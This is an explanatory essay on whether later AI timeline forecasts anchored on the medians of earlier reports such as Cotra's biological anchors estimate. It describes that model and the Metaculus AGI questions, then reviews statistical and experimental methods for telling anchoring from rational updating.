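# Did Later AI Forecasts Anchor on the Medians of Influential Earlier Reports?

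## The 2050 estimate and the first Metaculus dates for AGI

People who study the future of artificial intelligence call their forecasts of when it will reach major milestones "AI timelines". A forecaster usually spreads probability over many years, but readers usually remember only the median, the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI risk, released a draft now widely known as the biological anchors report. It gave a median of about 2050 for "transformative AI". The same year, users of the forecasting website Metaculus began giving dates for two versions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into an aggregate called the community prediction.

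Cotra's estimate spread further than her argument for it. The draft runs to more than 200 pages with its appendices. In *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 summary, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, judged it likely both that the work had strongly influenced many AI safety researchers and that few people had read it in full. One thing that can go wrong in such cases is anchoring, the psychological term for adjusting too little from a number seen earlier, which gives that number more influence than its information justifies. Whether later AI forecasts anchored on the 2020 numbers depends partly on what those numbers were and how much reasoning supported them.

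### How Cotra reached a date

Cotra forecast an economic event, the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), by which she meant software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* gives her working definition as AI that drives growth in gross world product to around 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. At that pace, the world economy would double in about four years or less.

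Nobody can extrapolate directly to such an event, so Cotra used trends to estimate something narrower, the year when some project could afford the computation needed to train a single transformative model. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP, she treated that year as a proxy for the arrival of TAI. The method therefore combines an estimate of how much computation the training would take with a projection of how much computation money could buy.

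The first half starts from an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, that the human brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) per second. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) took a central value of 10¹⁵ and raised it tenfold to allow for how sophisticated the neural networks of 2020 seemed compared with brains. On this estimate, a transformative model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much material as a person does in a second. She inferred from the usual ratio of computation to size in existing networks that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

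Training such a model costs far more than running it. Cotra used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the computation per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples that a model of that size needs. Experiments on existing networks suggested an exponent α of about 0.8, so the data requirement grows a little more slowly than the model. H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For predicting the next word of a customer service call, H may be close to one word. For learning a new skill over several months, it may be months.

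Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought any value from one second to several years was plausible. She split the range into three hypotheses: a short horizon of up to about 15 minutes, a medium one of up to about 11 days, and a long one beyond that. Because H multiplies all the other factors, training takes about a thousand times more compute with each step up from one hypothesis to the next. No measurement available in 2020 could determine which hypothesis was right.

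Three other biological anchors, Cotra's term for benchmarks from nature, skip parts of this calculation. The lifetime hypothesis starts from the computation a human brain performs before adulthood, about 10²⁴ FLOP over 10⁹ seconds. Cotra centred her estimate about a thousand times higher because machine learning systems need many more examples than people do. For the evolution hypothesis, she estimated the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the arithmetic as 10¹⁶ seconds, times 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment, times 10⁵ FLOP per second for each, treating every animal as a nematode for simplicity. The genome hypothesis keeps the brain's processing rate but replaces the parameter count with the size of the human genome, and assumes a long horizon.

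Some of these distributions included amounts of computation that companies could already buy. Cotra reasoned that if so little were enough, somebody would probably have built a transformative model already. She set the probability to zero below 10²³ FLOP, the amount DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system, and reduced it on a sliding scale up to 10²⁷. These adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one.

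She then weighted the hypotheses by judgement, and said that this step depended on intuitions that differ from person to person.

| Hypothesis | Median FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest fall by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | about 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | about 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | about 1,000-fold |
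| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | about 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | about 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | about 100,000-fold |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% | – | – |

The last two columns belong to the second half of the method, which starts with algorithmic progress. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. Cotra's best evidence came from image recognition, where the computation needed for a fixed level of accuracy had halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three and a half years, depending on the hypothesis. Her reason, quoted in a comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, was that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody had yet trained a transformative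 model whose computation they could try to reduce.

Cotra also assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that this amount would double every two and a half years, up to a ceiling. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, then rise with GDP at 3% a year. She based the 1% limit on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

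A rough calculation for the medium-horizon hypothesis shows how these assumptions produce a date for TAI. By 2045, algorithmic progress has reached its thousandfold limit, lowering the median requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. A dollar then buys about 10²⁰ FLOP, and one per cent of an economy that began at the size of the United States in 2020 is roughly $440 billion. The largest affordable run is therefore about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP, just above the requirement. It was just below the year before, so the median requirement first becomes affordable in 2045. Cotra's model makes the same comparison for every year across the whole weighted distribution, and the share of the distribution that is affordable in a given year is the probability of TAI by then.

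### The outputs, and what they were for

With Cotra's preferred inputs the model gives about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Epoch AI. In her own later account, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, put the original results at roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. She added that both were close to her overall view at the time, since other ways of thinking about the question had done little to move her. The 2050 figure was thus a model's output and a person's considered opinion at once. (She shortened her median to 2040 in that same post.)

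Writers quote different years for the same model. Epoch AI and Alexander both give 2052, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. At least one reader who went through the spreadsheet row by row got 2053. Cotra reported 2050 because, as Epoch AI explains, a round number avoids suggesting too much precision. The discrepancy is trivial compared with the uncertainty, but anyone tracing the estimate's influence needs to treat 2050, 2052 and 2053 as one estimate rather than three that agree.

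Cotra also considered how much her estimates could change under other reasonable inputs. Her most aggressive plausible median was about 2040 and her most conservative about 2090. She thought anything from 2% to 45% might be defensible for TAI by 2036, and anything from 60% to 90% for TAI this century. People who cited her headline estimate seldom included this range. Cotra released the work on the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020 in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), where she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux" and asked people not to share key graphics on social media.

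The model came with a spreadsheet in which readers could enter their own values. Alexander used it to give more weight to the lifetime hypothesis and none to the genome, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, lower economic growth to 2%, speed up algorithmic progress and slow the fall in hardware prices. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. This is limited evidence of robustness, because some of his changes offset each other and he did not change the model's structure or its estimates of what each hypothesis requires. In a 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he judged that a date centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible, although most of the assumptions that contemporaries had attacked held up.

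Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, thought it was a mistake to treat 2050 as a best guess. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he conceded most of the standard criticisms of Cotra's model. He doubted that anyone would build TAI through one enormous run of trial and error, or that computing power was the only serious obstacle. Suitable training data and environments might take decades to assemble, or a breakthrough in algorithms might make the giant runs unnecessary. He contrasted the model with a climate model, which predicts a particular temperature by combining a best guess for every major factor. Because Cotra's model omits factors that are almost certain to matter, he argued, it does not identify a most likely year.

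Karnofsky used it to set limits on reasonable opinion. By 2060 even absurdly large training runs should be affordable, so he would be mildly surprised if TAI had not arrived by then. He would usually translate mild surprise into a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% here because he thought a claim this large carries a burden of proof. He said he could sympathise with anyone between 25% and 75%. He put TAI by 2036 at 10% or more, and TAI by 2100 at two in three. His median was therefore 2060, even though *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, his December 2021 answer to the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, called the method the biggest input to his timelines that did not rest on trusting other people.

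A reviewer commenting under *Draft report on AI timelines* did not accept this modest reading and used the climate comparison the other way round, arguing that Cotra's framework was to AI forecasting what real climate models are to climate forecasting, and that everyone should derive their timelines from variations on it. On that view, forecasters should change the framework's inputs instead of averaging Cotra's date with dates from other methods. The reviewer was recommending the framework rather than Cotra's date, and thought the distribution of training requirements should be substantially lower than she had put it. Forecasters who followed this advice would still share many assumptions with Cotra, even where their medians differed from hers.

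### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus users were forecasting something else. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020, eight months before Cotra posted her draft. It defines "weakly general" AI through four tests, all of which a typical college-educated person could pass easily:

- a Turing test (conversation with judges who try to tell the machine from a human) at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award;
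- at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, multiple-choice questions that depend on everyday knowledge of the world;
- a score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, explored from the screen image alone in, as *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises the rule, the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

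One unified system has to do all of this, so four specialised programs behind a common interface would not count. The system should be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in the game.

The second question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 23 August 2020, less than four weeks before Cotra's post, and has stricter criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question, includes the requirement that a single system be able to reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test. Participants may exchange text, images and audio, and the judges are instructed to ask difficult questions that favour the human. According to the text on Longterm Wiki, the criteria also include general robotic capabilities, so software that only reads and writes could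 not satisfy them.

The earliest forecasts on both questions came before the public release of the biological anchors report, so its published median cannot have shaped them. Forecasters who joined or updated after September 2020 could have read the report.

### Why the dates do not line up

A Metaculus date for AGI and a date for TAI can differ even if the forecasters agree about the pace of progress. A system could meet every criterion for weakly general AI, including passing an exam and exploring a video game, years before AI had anything like the Industrial Revolution's effect on economic growth. TAI could also come first, because Cotra's definition allows a collection of programs to have that effect together, while both Metaculus questions require a single system. Software that automated most scientific research but could not control a robot might count as TAI and still fail the general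 AI question. Metaculus users also forecast when somebody will have built, tested and announced a system, whereas Cotra calculated when somebody could afford to train one.

The definition of AGI alone can shift a forecast by several years. In a 2025 snapshot, Metaculus's community prediction was May 2027 for weakly general AI and July 2032 for general AI. Forecasts with different definitions still appear side by side. In a review of timeline forecasts from 2022 and 2023, Epoch AI listed the biological anchors report at 2052 and Metaculus at 2039 in a single column of medians, with a warning that the sources define the event differently. Part of that thirteen-year gap comes from the different definitions, and part from the two years of AI progress that the Metaculus forecasters had seen and Cotra had not.

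Agreement between forecasts is just as hard to interpret. When Alexander wrote in early 2022, Metaculus showed a median of 2052, the same as the model's, and he pointed out that its forecasters could have read the report. He also cited a survey of 352 AI experts, who had answered before the report existed and gave a median of 2062 for machines that outperform humans at all tasks. Dates around the middle of the century were common before Cotra published hers. Alexander was also uneasy about her number because four of her six hypotheses gave dates within twenty years of 2050, even though they were built from quite different biological quantities.

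Suppose a forecaster publishes a median of 2045 for TAI in 2022. She could have reached that date in any of three ways. She may have re-derived it, estimating the training requirement and the growth of spending from her own evidence without starting from anyone else's date. Or she may have started at 2050 and subtracted five years because recent language models impressed her. If 2050 was a fair summary of what people knew in 2020, and the new models justified a five-year change, then 2045 is the right answer and starting from 2050 saved her a lot of work. She anchored only if the evidence in front of her called for a larger move, to 2035 for example, and she stopped at 2045 because she had started at 2050.

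## How to tell anchoring from reasonable learning

Anchoring is hard to prove because nobody can observe what a person would have forecast without seeing the earlier number. Economists have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s, mostly with forecasts of inflation and growth. They have thousands of predictions of statistics published monthly or yearly. TAI will arrive only once, if at all, so some of their methods don't work well for TAI forecasts.

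### The same formula for bias and for learning

It helps to write a later forecast F as a weighted average:

F = wA + (1 − w)P

Here A is the earlier number, P is the forecast a forecaster would have made without seeing it, and w is the weight she puts on it. Suppose A is 2050 and her own evidence in 2023 points to a P of 2032. If w is 0.4, she publishes 0.4 × 2050 + 0.6 × 2032, or about 2039, which is seven years later than she would have forecast without seeing the earlier number.

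*Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and its Effect on Market Prices* (Campbell and Sharpe, 2007) used this equation to study forecasts of monthly economic statistics, with the average of recent releases as A. It took P to be the forecaster's unbiased prediction, which already made proper use of past releases, so any extra weight on A was a mistake. That assumption does not suit AI forecasts, because P leaves out whatever a reader could legitimately learn from Cotra's report. Some weight on A may therefore improve the forecast.

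A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, arrives at the same formula. Let her treat P and A as two noisy measurements of one unknown date, with independent, bell-shaped errors whose standard deviations are σ_P and σ_A. Bayes' rule tells her to trust the more precise measurement more, and the correct weight on A is

w* = σ_P² / (σ_A² + σ_P²)

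If her own estimate is typically wrong by 10 years and the earlier one by about 12, w* is 0.4 and she publishes 2039, the same year as the anchored forecaster. Anchoring is the amount by which w exceeds w*. A single published date gives only F, and many combinations of w, w* and P are consistent with it.

Jeff Fuhrer, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that economic forecasters move towards the most recent median forecast. He suggested that this may be a simple way for people who do not know the true structure of the economy to filter information. The median reflects other people's knowledge, so relying on it can be sensible.

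The correct weight is smaller when the forecaster and the earlier report rely on the same evidence. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the formula becomes

w* = (σ_P² − ρσ_Aσ_P) / (σ_A² + σ_P² − 2ρσ_Aσ_P)

With the same standard deviations as before, a correlation of 0.5 lowers w* from 0.4 to about 0.3, and a correlation of 0.8 lowers it almost to zero. Someone who has already studied the hardware trends and brain estimates in Cotra's report learns little more from its forecast date. If she still gives that date a weight of 0.4, she counts the same evidence twice. The correct weight also falls as the report ages, since a forecaster in 2023 has seen language models that Cotra had not.

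A weighted average can describe where a forecast lies, but it is not always a good rule for choosing one. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that fixed-weight averages use forecasters' information inefficiently and are under-confident. Suppose two people both forecast 2060, and each then makes a separate discovery that moves her forecast to 2045. Together the discoveries justify a date before 2045, but any weighted average of the two new forecasts is still 2045.

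### Other reasons to stay near an earlier date

Several processes other than anchoring can leave a forecast close to 2050, and each would leave different traces.

A forecaster who defers does so deliberately. She may privately favour 2032 but settle on 2039 because Cotra has studied the question for much longer. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Independent impressions*, Aird (2021) defined an independent impression as what a person would believe if she set aside her knowledge of what others believe and how far to trust them. She may use their reasons, but the mere fact that they hold a view counts only towards her "all-things-considered belief". According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*, the idea seems to go back to a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who regretted that people had no accepted term for an opinion formed before hearing everyone else's.

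Asking a forecaster for both her independent impression and her overall view therefore helps to separate deference from anchoring. If she is deferring, she can report 2032 as her impression and 2039 as her overall view. A forecaster who has anchored may give 2039 for both and sincerely believe that Cotra did not influence the figure. Her independent impression is then not the P in the formula, because P is the forecast of someone who has never seen Cotra's 2050. To detect the difference, a researcher would have to compare her impression with those of similar people who had not seen that number.

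Herding affects what people publish, and may leave their beliefs untouched. A researcher who believes 2032 might announce 2039 because her colleagues all say 2050 and she does not want to look like a crank. Baley and Turén (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, modelled a forecaster who tries to keep the following total low:

(f − π)² + r(f − C)² + κ (paid only when she changes her forecast)

Here f is her published forecast, π is the outcome and C is the consensus. The number r measures how much she minds differing from the consensus, and κ is a fixed penalty for revising. If κ is zero, her best choice is a weighted average of her own expectation and the consensus, with a weight of r/(1 + r) on the consensus. An r of two-thirds gives a weight of 0.4, so herding also produces a forecast of 2039.

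Baley and Turén fitted their model to a Bloomberg survey of about 100 forecasters of American inflation each year. Between 2010 and 2019, the forecasters revised in only 43% of months, although new inflation figures came out every month. When they revised, they tended to move closer to the consensus. The model's simulated forecasters held perfectly Bayesian beliefs and still produced patterns that other economists had attributed to psychological bias. An AI forecaster who has published the same date for two years may likewise have changed her mind during that time.

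If the cause is herding, the pull should weaken when people forecast anonymously and are rewarded for accuracy. Herded forecasts should also move when the consensus moves, whereas forecasts anchored on 2050 should stay near that date. Anonymity won't always remove herding, since a busy forecaster may copy her public figure into the private form.

An information cascade begins when people sensibly learn from each other's conclusions without seeing the evidence behind them. Suppose one researcher publishes 2050. A second has weak evidence for 2035 but trusts the first more than herself, so she also publishes 2050. A third has similar evidence for 2035, sees that the first two agree, and publishes 2050 too. None of them has been careless, but the group has lost two pieces of evidence, and a fourth researcher will see what looks like three independent estimates. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and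 colleagues (2024) write in their review of the theory, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, that learning in a cascade can stop completely, while the resulting mass behaviour is fragile. This fragility helps distinguish a cascade from anchoring. If the researchers published their private evidence, or modestly surprising public evidence appeared, many researchers in a cascade should switch at once and by a large amount, whereas anchored forecasters would move in the same direction but not far enough.

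An earlier report can influence a later forecast through an input that the later model copies. A modeller in 2024 might copy Cotra's distribution for the computation that TAI requires, update the spending and hardware figures, and get 2041 without considering Cotra's median of 2050. Anyone with the modeller's spreadsheet can replace the copied distribution and see how far the date moves. If it moves to 2033 and the modeller adopts that date, the copied distribution explains the difference. If she keeps 2041, or adjusts the new result back towards it, anchoring becomes a more plausible explanation.

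Forecasts based on the same evidence can agree without one influencing another. Two people who study the same chip prices and language models may both arrive at 2045, even if one has read Cotra and the other has never heard of her. The test is whether forecasters who did not know the report cluster around the same date as those who did. A difference between the two groups would still need careful interpretation, because people who know the report also tend to differ from others in profession, friends and interest in AI risk.

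### Why an unchanged median is a shorter forecast

Comparisons of forecasts from different years have to allow for the time between them. Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster gives TAI the same chance of arriving in each future year if it hasn't arrived already, and that her median is 2050, 30 years away. The yearly chance is then 1 − 2^(−1/30), or about 2.3%. If two years pass without TAI and she learns nothing else, the yearly chance is still 2.3% and her median moves to 2052. She has to raise the yearly chance to about 2.4% to keep her median at 2050, so repeating the same date can look like anchoring even though she has slightly shortened her forecast.

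How far the median moves depends on how much probability the forecaster had placed on the years that have passed. Let G(t) be the probability she originally gave to TAI arriving by year t. If TAI has not arrived by year t, and she has learned nothing else, her new median is the year in which her original cumulative probability reaches (1 + G(t))/2. Cotra's model gave about 8% by 2030. If TAI has not arrived by then, the model's median moves to the year in which the original curve passes 54%, only a few years after the original median of 2052. A forecaster who had put a third of her probability on the 2020s would have to move her median much further.

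This changes the estimate of w in the worked example. If the earlier forecast assumed a constant yearly chance, its median would have moved from 2050 to 2053 by 2023. A forecaster with a P of 2032 who published 2039 would then have given the earlier forecast a weight of about a third instead of 0.4.

Tests should therefore use the probability that TAI arrives by a fixed date. On the constant-chance forecast, the probability of TAI by 2050 is 50% in 2020 and falls to 47.6% by 2022 if nothing but time has passed. A forecaster who still gives 50% in 2022 has added 2.4 percentage points. For any other distribution and any fixed date D, the figure to expect after a quiet period is

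(G(D) − G(t)) / (1 − G(t))

The small yearly falls are consistent with the rule that rational people cannot predict the direction of their own revisions, because each year also carries a 2.3% chance that TAI arrives and the probability jumps to 100%. The rare jump balances the frequent falls. But TAI has not arrived yet, so the data contain only the falls, and a researcher has to subtract them before looking for anchoring. If a forecaster has published only a median, the researcher has to guess the shape of the rest of the forecaster's distribution to do this.

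### Whether one revision predicts the next

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed a test that needs no knowledge of the evidence a forecaster saw. It applies to repeated forecasts of the same event. Write ΔF_t for the latest revision and ΔF_(t−1) for the one before, and estimate

ΔF_t = α + βΔF_(t−1) + error

An efficient forecaster has α = 0 and β = 0. *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts* (Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates, 2003) explains that the error in today's forecast equals the sum of all the revisions still to come. If past revisions helped to predict future ones, the forecaster could have improved today's forecast using only her own records. An efficient forecaster's path towards the outcome should therefore look spiky. A smooth path, with repeated revisions in the same direction, suggests that she is responding late to old news.

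Suppose someone gives TAI by 2040 a probability of 20%, and new evidence justifies 60%. Each year she puts a weight w of 0.4 on her previous forecast and 0.6 on the evidence. Her forecast rises to 44%, then 53.6%, then about 57.4%. The increases are 24, 9.6 and about 3.8 percentage points, each 0.4 times the one before, so β equals w in this simple case. Nordhaus found positive correlations between successive revisions in 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices.

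The Nordhaus test can detect delayed updating but misses a permanent pull toward a fixed number, a limitation that matters for the 2020 estimates. The forecaster in the example is anchored on her own last forecast, so her anchor changes as she updates. If she instead stayed anchored on Cotra's original probability, with the same weight w every year, then ΔF = (1 − w)ΔP. She would make only 60% of the correct revision in response to each piece of news, but her revisions would be as unpredictable as the news itself, so β would be zero.

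Campbell and Sharpe's equation gives a way to detect the permanent pull when outcomes are available. Rearranged in the terms used here, it implies that

expected outcome − F = [w / (1 − w)] × (F − A)

If forecasters anchor, a forecast that has moved down from the anchor should on average turn out too high, and one that has moved up should turn out too low. Campbell and Sharpe tested this on more than a hundred monthly releases of each statistic. For TAI there is no outcome to test against. The method is open to dispute even when outcomes are available. Hess and Orbe (2013) argued in *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts?* that it gives misleading results when analysts know more than the test assumes, and found that correcting for the supposed bias did not improve the forecasts.

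The Nordhaus test can start before the event occurs, but it needs many revisions. With n revisions, the standard error of β is roughly 1/√n. Five revisions by one person give a standard error of about 0.45, which is larger than the 0.4 in the example. An estimate of 0.4 needs about 25 revisions to be two standard errors from zero. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (1984), Nordhaus and Durlauf had about 1,200 revisions and concluded that forecasters process news slowly and seem averse to large, rapid changes. Bakhshi and his colleagues had about 23 monthly forecasts for each of seven year-end inflation rates, and their tests on revisions found no significant evidence of inefficiency.

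*Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) recommended pooling several events to gain statistical power when there are few forecasts of each. A researcher studying AI forecasts could pool revisions by many forecasters, or add questions about particular benchmarks. This would add less power than the same number of independent revisions would, because one impressive language model can move all the forecasts in the same week.

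A non-zero β can have more than one cause. Franses, Chang and McAleer (2011), in *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions*, found published estimates of β from about −0.5 to 0.5. They modelled a forecast as the output of a statistical model plus the expert's intuition, and showed that different combinations of the two can produce the same β. A positive value may mean that the expert plays down the latest news, exaggerates an earlier trend, or both.

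People often leave a forecast unchanged for months, which creates a further difficulty. Lahiri and Zhao (2020), in *The Nordhaus Test with Many Zeros*, adapted the test by treating an unchanged forecast as one whose underlying revision they could not observe. With that correction, individual forecasters in an American business survey appeared to over-react to news, and an unchanged forecast was a poor sign of inattention.

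Inferring anchoring from group medians is riskier still. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, examined 22 series from two surveys of professional forecasters and found that individuals usually over-reacted to news, while the consensus of the same people usually under-reacted. Both can happen because each forecaster responds to her own information and not to what the others have learned, so the average takes time to absorb it all. Similarly, according to the forecasting review *Forecasting* (2020), regressing outcomes on consensus forecasts can make the consensus look inefficient even when every forecaster uses her partial information well. Isiklar (2004), in *On aggregation bias in fixed-event forecast efficiency tests*, advised against using the immediately preceding revision when testing a consensus. A Metaculus community prediction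 that falls smoothly for a year is therefore weak evidence that any individual user has anchored.

### Whether beliefs move as much as uncertainty falls

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compared how much a person changes her mind with how much surer she becomes. Let π_t be the probability she gives at time t to a yes-or-no event, such as TAI by 2040. Her movement is the sum of her squared revisions:

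m = Σ(π_(t+1) − π_t)²

Her uncertainty at any time is π(1 − π), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The reduction in uncertainty over the whole period is

u = π_start(1 − π_start) − π_end(1 − π_end)

For a Bayesian, m and u are equal on average, whatever kind of evidence she receives. Suppose she watches two fair coins land, one after the other, and estimates the probability that both will be heads. She begins at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the coins come up heads then tails, her estimate rises to 50% and then falls to zero, a movement of 5/16. If the first coin is tails, her estimate falls to zero immediately, a movement of 1/16. The average movement over all four possible results is 3/16, the same as her initial uncertainty.

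Movement is generally smaller than the fall in uncertainty when people give too much weight to old beliefs or too little to new evidence, and larger when they make the opposite mistakes. Suppose someone raises her probability of TAI by 2040 from 60% to 70%, then 80%, then 90%. Her movement is 0.03, while her uncertainty has fallen by 0.15, which suggests that her steps were too small.

A forecaster's record alone would not show that she anchored. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe, with the same small chance of one each day. As days pass without a gaffe, a rational observer's confidence rises in tiny steps, and if none ever comes, her total movement stays close to zero. The wait for TAI works the same way in reverse, since every quiet year slightly lowers the chance of arrival by a fixed date. A researcher can conclude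 from a single record that a forecaster moved too much, but not that she moved too little, which is the pattern anchoring would produce.

Many records together allow a test in both directions. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3. A revision of 10 percentage points adds 0.01, so reaching 3 takes 300 such revisions, or 1,200 revisions of 5 points. Questions that resolve need far fewer records, since twelve that start at 50% and run to a known answer have an expected total of 3. The records should also be independent, and the forecasts of several hundred people all waiting for TAI are not. For their main application, Augenblick and Rabin used nearly 300 geopolitical events and more than 3,000 forecasters, whose forecasts moved on average 20% more than their uncertainty fell.

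The choice of date also matters, because the difference between m and u for one revision is (2π_t − 1)(π_t − π_(t+1)), which is zero whenever the starting probability is 50%. If a forecaster's median for TAI was 2050, we can't tell from her first revision to the probability of TAI by 2050 how well she handled the evidence. Her forecasts for 2036 or 2070 would be more useful. A forecaster who completely ignores a piece of evidence can also pass the test, since her beliefs match those of a rational person who never received it.

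Forecast dates alone are not enough to tell anchoring from reasonable learning. Augenblick and Rabin proved that if we don't know how uncertain a person was, any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could have come from a rational one. A move from 2050 to 2035 may be large for someone who was sure of the date to within five years but trivial for someone who was sure only to within fifty. Median years have the same problem, which is another reason to collect probabilities for fixed dates.

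### What happens after a withdrawal or a correction

The Bayesian and the anchored forecaster who both published 2039 part company if Cotra's number loses its standing. Suppose its author withdraws it because of an arithmetical mistake that tells nobody anything else about AI. The correct weight on 2050 drops to zero. The Bayesian goes all the way back to her own 2032, and so does the person who was deliberately deferring. If the forecaster stops at 2036, the weight that remains is

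w_left = (F_after − P) / (A − P) = (2036 − 2032) / (2050 − 2032)

or about 0.22. No credible information supports that weight any longer, so anchoring is a good explanation for it.

Similarly, if the author corrects the estimate from 2050 to 2040 and the forecaster still gives it a justified weight of 0.4, her date should move four years earlier, from about 2039 to 2035. Someone who re-derived her date without using the estimate should not move it at all. If a later model inherited an input that has since been corrected, the benchmark is the date the model gives with the corrected value. If the published date moves by less than the recalculated one, the modeller needs some other reason for the difference.

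Real corrections are usually hard to interpret. When Cotra brought her own median forward to 2040 in 2022, other forecasters could see the same new AI systems that she could. If another forecaster revised a median by four years that year, the reason might be trust in Cotra, the new systems, or both. A researcher would want to know when each forecaster learned of Cotra's change and what else they learned around then.

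In principle, this test works with one forecaster and one withdrawal if P is known. It usually isn't, and the best substitute is the average forecast of comparable people who never saw the number. Individual forecasts vary a lot, so this comparison needs many people. If the standard deviation within each group is 10 years, detecting a leftover pull of four years with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 100 people who saw the number and 100 who did not. An experimenter can create those groups by randomly choosing who sees the number.

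## Experiments and economic forecasts in which people saw an earlier number

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have run experiments in which different groups see different numbers before making an estimate. In the best-known case, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45% among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

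Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, worked out how to measure the strength of the pull. They first had one group of students estimate 15 quantities without seeing any numbers. The 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers became the low and high anchors for two other groups. The anchoring index is

index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

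For the length of the Mississippi, the anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles. The median estimate was 300 miles in the low-anchor group and 1,500 in the high-anchor group, compared with 800 among students who saw no anchor. The anchoring index is the difference between the two groups' medians divided by the difference between the anchors, which is 1,200/1,930, or about 0.62. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the medians were as far apart as the anchors. The index for the wheel-of-fortune experiment is 20/55, or about 0.36.

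The index is an estimate of w in the formula F = wA + (1 − w)P. Because the anchors are randomly assigned, P is about the same in both groups and cancels out when one group's estimate is subtracted from the other's. The index can therefore be calculated without knowing P, but it doesn't show how much of w is a mistake. A number from a wheel should get no weight, so the whole 0.36 is anchoring. The Mississippi question is less clear, since a student might reasonably assume that a researcher who asks about 2,000 miles has picked a sensible number.

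### Large replications, and numbers that had no effect

Other laboratories have replicated this finding, though they have failed to replicate many others in psychology from that period. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, tested four of the 1995 quantities on 36 samples totaling 6,344 participants. They told participants a true limit instead of asking them a question, for example that Chicago had more than 200,000 inhabitants or that it had fewer than 5 million. Participants who read the first statement estimated about 1 million on average, and those who read the second estimated 3 million. The effect was statistically significant for all four quantities in every sample.

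Klein and colleagues found smaller raw differences between the groups than the original 1995 study did for all four quantities. Their effect sizes were larger, however, when measured in the usual way by d, the difference between the groups divided by the spread of answers within them. They found values from 1.17 to 2.42, compared with 0.93 for the original study. This doesn't show that anchoring was stronger the second time, because the 0.93 came from an average correlation across 15 questions in a differently designed study and so is not really comparable.

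Calculated from means instead of medians, the index in the replication was about 0.5 for the height of Mount Everest and 0.25 for the distance from San Francisco to New York. People may have known more about the distance. That would fit the Bayesian formula, and it would suggest that forecasts of TAI are susceptible to anchoring, since nobody knows its date precisely.

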